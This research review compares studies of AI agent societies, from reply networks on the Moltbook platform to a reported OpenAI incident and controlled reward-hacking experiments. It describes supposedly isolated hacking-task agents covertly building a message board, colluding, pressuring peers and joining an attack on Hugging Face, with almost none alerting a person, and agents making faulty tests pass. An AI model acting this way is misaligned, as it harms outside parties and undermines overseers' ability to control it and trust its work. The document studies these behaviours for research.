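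*Topological Collapse of Higher-Order Interactions Bottlenecks Collective Intelligence in AI Agent Societies* (Lu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study, covering 174,458 active accounts from January to March. It reports that 93.5% of posts received no reply. This is probably a mix-up, because Holtz found that 93.5% of comments received no reply and that 94.6% of posts had at least one comment. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) similarly reports that 93% of posts had comments in a sample from the first twelve days. Many later posts may still have gone unanswered, because posts averaged 8.3 comments in Holtz's data but only 1.3 in Lu and colleagues' data.

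Comments show which accounts respond to which, so researchers can use them to map part of the attention network. In Holtz's map, 20% of links ran in both directions. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities*, found 13%, and Price and colleagues found 1%. The 1% figure is almost certainly too low, because Price and colleagues could not collect replies to comments and must have had only a small part of the posts. They had 20,040 posts up to 8 February, while Li and colleagues had 122,438 by 4 February. One-way attention is also common among people. *Form Without Function* (2026) cites a study in which 22% of follower relationships on Twitter were mutual, though following someone is not the same as answering them.

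Attention was extremely unequal. In Price and colleagues' sample, the top 1% of accounts received 97% of the upvotes. In Li and colleagues' network, the median account had five links and the best-connected account had 16,879.

The accounts with the most links did not necessarily have the largest audience. In Price and colleagues' network, one account commented on posts by 3,473 others, but no account received comments from more than 423. None of the top 20 commenters was among the top 20 recipients of comments. An attacker who counts links to find the kind of hub that can overturn a convention in the naming game could therefore pick the wrong accounts. Comments also don't show which agents read a post and acted on it without responding.

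### Who ran the accounts

People may have written some of the posts, and one person could run many accounts. Price and colleagues cite a Reuters report that account checks were weak, and they avoid saying which accounts were autonomous. Lu and colleagues found that 35% of profiled accounts were linked to a verified Twitter/X identity, but the link only suggests who owned an account, not who wrote its posts.

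They also looked for four signs of coordinated accounts: very high volume, rapid bursts, near-duplicate text and many accounts posting at once. Two-thirds of accounts showed at least one sign, 37% showed two, and fewer than 0.1% showed three. The most common sign was a burst of posts less than a second apart. Such bursts are good evidence of automation, but the site is meant for automated accounts, so they are poor evidence of coordination. Duplicate text may be better evidence. Holtz found that 34% of messages were exact copies of others, and that seven templates, some of them promoting cryptocurrency, made up 16% of all messages.

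Inequality remained high when Lu and colleagues removed the flagged accounts, whichever threshold they used, so the hubs are probably real. It is much less certain that the hubs arose from agents' own choices.

### Do hubs stop agents from acting together?

Lu and colleagues argue that hubs prevent collective behaviour by turning discussions into broadcasts, however capable the agents are. Their main measure compares how many threads each participant in a discussion has joined across the whole site. The score is 1 if everyone has joined the same number, and it falls towards 0 if one participant has joined far more than the rest. If one agent has joined 25 threads and four others have joined only the one they share with it, that thread scores 0.17. Moltbook averaged 0.41, compared with 0.52 for Reddit and 0.69 for face-to-face contacts at a conference. But the score does not measure who replied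 to whom, so five agents that post in the same thread without replying to one another can still score 1.

Lu and colleagues then ran discussions with 22 language models and got nearly identical scores for all of them under the same arrangement. They treat this as evidence that the bottleneck does not depend on the model. However, the score depends only on which agents joined each thread, and their program decided that, so the model had almost no chance to affect it. When agents met in pairs, all 22 models scored 0.000, even though Lu and colleagues define the score only for groups of three or more. The models did differ in whether they adopted a proposed norm of stating a confidence level and giving numbered reasons. Under identical conditions, almost no GLM-5 agents adopted it, while almost all GPT-5.4 agents did.

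In a separate simulation without language models, 5% of 100 agents started with a norm:

| How agents met | Final share with the norm |
| --- | --- |
| Pairs | 91% |
| Pairs, if both were willing | 92% |
| Groups of three | 2% |
| Groups of five | 0.3% |

In pairs, an agent had a 5% chance of adopting the norm each time it met an adopter. In groups, it could adopt the norm only if a majority of the group already had. When 5% of agents started with the norm, an agent's two random partners in a group of three were both adopters only about once in 400 meetings, so the norm had little chance of spreading. When 15% started with it, the norm reached 97% of agents.

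Lu and colleagues' theory concerns this sudden jump, but a norm can also spread without one, as it did in pairs. The simulation changed the adoption rule and the group size together, so it cannot show which of the two mattered. Its results show that a majority rule can block a small minority, as expected. They do not show that hubs stop agents from acting together, because the simulation contained no hubs. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that data from one site cannot separate the effects of the agents from those of the site's feed and ranking system.

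### A message board among isolated agents

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, and meant each agent to work alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files over five days, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, which both study risks from AI. About 95% of the agents involved ran an internal model, which OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes as a research prototype not intended for release.

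Perhaps 30% to 40% of ExploitGym's tasks are impossible to solve in the required way. Agents given these tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some noticed traces of other agents in a shared software repository. Late on 8 July, an agent that later called itself PHASEONE10841 posted a request for help there. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

Agents had built such boards before. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a security alert on 27 June led staff to an improvised message board, but they decided not to stop the evaluation. On 6 July, OpenAI replaced the repository, which erased the board's messages. The experiments restarted the next day, and within 24 hours agents were again leaving messages for one another. PHASEONE10841 founded the main board without knowing about a smaller one that others had started a few hours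 earlier. Deleting the old messages did not prevent new boards, because new agents came up with the idea again.

### Coordinators, newcomers and refusals

Coordinators emerged even though every agent could read the whole board and none started with a larger audience. About ten hours after the first message, an agent with the same task as the founder joined and took the name PHASEONE[big]. It had much more budget left than the founder, so the founder handed over its notes. PHASEONE[big] then began assigning work to other agents, who often passed some of it on. It sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work traceable to it.

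Different agents coordinated the attack on Hugging Face. One of them, JAN183411, took on the role after a technical breakthrough. Coordinators thus gained influence through spare time, inherited notes and useful results, although the board gave every agent the same exposure.

The board also became less of a pure broadcast channel. By 10 July, the list of messages was so long that one agent created an inbox for itself. Another agent had tried this five hours earlier and received no messages, but this time the idea spread. At least 39% of ordinary messages were replies that named a sender or recipient. Agents also developed signals for pausing work and vetoing plans, with mixed success. One agent gave the others only about 40 seconds to object before it went ahead.

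Early on 11 July, an agent found a way to read files on a Hugging Face server, and a second agent reproduced the result. The share of agents on the board that had joined the attack then rose from about 20% to more than 90%. Wijk and colleagues had a language model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. It classified 97 as wanting information about how OpenAI would score their tasks, 25 as following an assignment or division of labour, and 21 as wanting to help their peers. Most seem to have joined because the attack served a goal they already had. Many knew that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

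The 90% figure applies only to agents already on the board, many of which had found it while looking for ways to cheat. The agents on the board were a small fraction of the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched, so we can't infer from the figure how a typical agent would respond to one.

Agents on the board also persuaded others to act against their own interests. Coordinators sent recruiters to find agents with little budget left and ask them to run experiments that could make them fail their own tasks. Some of the agents they asked hesitated, then agreed under pressure.

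Few agents refused to take part in the attack. One decided to stay out because it judged the attack malicious. Another continued but would not restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. A third asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, and dropped the idea after a fourth vetoed it as social engineering, so an objection to a specific plan could change what another agent did. No agent alerted a person, and only three to six considered doing so.

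Early on 12 July, many agents stopped running at once, including the attack's main coordinators, and activity fell sharply. Because many ordinary agents stopped too, it is unclear whether removing the coordinators alone would have worked. The attack had also produced little of use to the agents.

OpenAI set the dates for the investigation, agreed its seven questions with the investigators, and could remove non-public information from the report. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They could not query the internal model or search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to request data. Their remit did not include how the behaviour arose in training. They estimate that the transcripts they eventually received covered just over 90% of activity on the board from 7 to 13 July. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had also taken part in the attack, to review the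 transcripts. It made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing, so the report's account of why agents joined is less reliable than its message counts.

### Copying a shortcut that the system accepted

A shared record can also spread rule-breaking without any coordinator. Vaid (2026) tested this in 17 experiments at Harvard Business School, reported in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would always fail. Agents were instructed not to bypass tests and to report any task they could not complete. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass.

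In the main team experiment, groups of 4 or 16 agents running GPT-5.6 Luna worked for three rounds and could read a record of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. A program marked each submission "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. When the record included an accepted cheat, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work.

This comparison may overstate the effect of seeing a cheat, because the teams produced their own records. If some problems were more tempting than others, agents working on those problems would be more likely both to see a cheat and to cheat themselves. In a later experiment, Vaid controlled the number of accepted cheats in the record:

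| Model | No cheats | One cheat | Three cheats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

One example still had a large effect, but not on every model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 trials where it could see an accepted cheat.

GPT-5.6 Luna's high starting rate of cheating probably came from the instructions. When agents working alone were told that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and were not told this.

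An accepted cheat shows an agent a method that works and suggests that using it is allowed. Vaid weakened that apparent permission by adding a line to the record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, and cheating fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw those cheats still cheated. Removing a rejected cheat from a shared record may therefore be safer than labeling it as rejected and leaving it there, though Vaid did not test this.

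Warnings worked best before a cheat was labeled "accepted". After an honest agent pointed out the faulty test and the rule in the team's chat, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat in the record had no label, compared with 82% when it was labeled "accepted".

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours. One planted agent in each network always cheated, and 64 planted agents were always honest. No code had an "accepted" label. On one problem, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

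Some of this cheating cannot have spread from the planted agent. It had only six neighbours, about 3% of the 191 ordinary agents in its network, so most of the cheating in the first round probably started independently. In a separate test, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, which may explain how this cheating began. Cheating reached 34% in random networks and 26% in clustered ones. Simple contagion would produce a difference in this direction, but the experiment was too small to establish one. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 submissions involved cheating.

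### Why one board was ignored and another organised an attack

Agents on Moltbook and on OpenAI's hidden board could all post to a large audience, so access to a broadcast channel cannot explain why they behaved so differently. Several other conditions differed too:

| | Moltbook | OpenAI's hidden board | Vaid's teams |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common task | None | Similar tasks, many of them impossible | The same problem |
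| Use of others' posts | Something to comment on | Tools and information for an agent's own task | Working code |
| Evidence that a post was useful | Upvotes | Other agents reproduced the result | An "accepted" label |
| Typical time active | A few minutes | Often days | Up to three rounds |

The shared task is probably the most important difference. A general way to cheat would have helped almost every agent on OpenAI's board, so each had a reason to read what others had found. A Moltbook agent usually gained nothing by answering a comment. Upvotes also did little to help it choose what to read, because they outnumbered downvotes by about 305 to 1 in Li and colleagues' data.

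Memory may also have mattered. OpenAI's agents could ask a question, keep working and return for the answer, and their notes remained on the board after they stopped. An agent cannot hold a conversation if its harness never brings it back to read the replies, and in Price and colleagues' sample, the median Moltbook account was active for only two and a half minutes.

OpenAI's agents were also much more alike. Nearly all ran the same model, and an OpenAI researcher told Wijk and colleagues that the agents had been trained to collaborate in some situations. This similarity could explain why strangers understood one another's messages so quickly and why two agents invented the inbox separately. It would also make the group less dependent on any one hub. Putting a price on attention, as Liu and colleagues did, might have limited PHASEONE[big]'s influence, but hundreds of other agents would still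 have had the same goal.

These explanations are hard to separate because the conditions changed together. The closest to a controlled comparison is Vaid's networks, where cheating spread on one problem and never appeared on another, with the same model and the same number of neighbours. A direct test of the common task's effect would put groups of identical agents on the same board, give agents in half the groups one shared problem and agents in the rest unrelated problems, and count how often agents used one another's posts.
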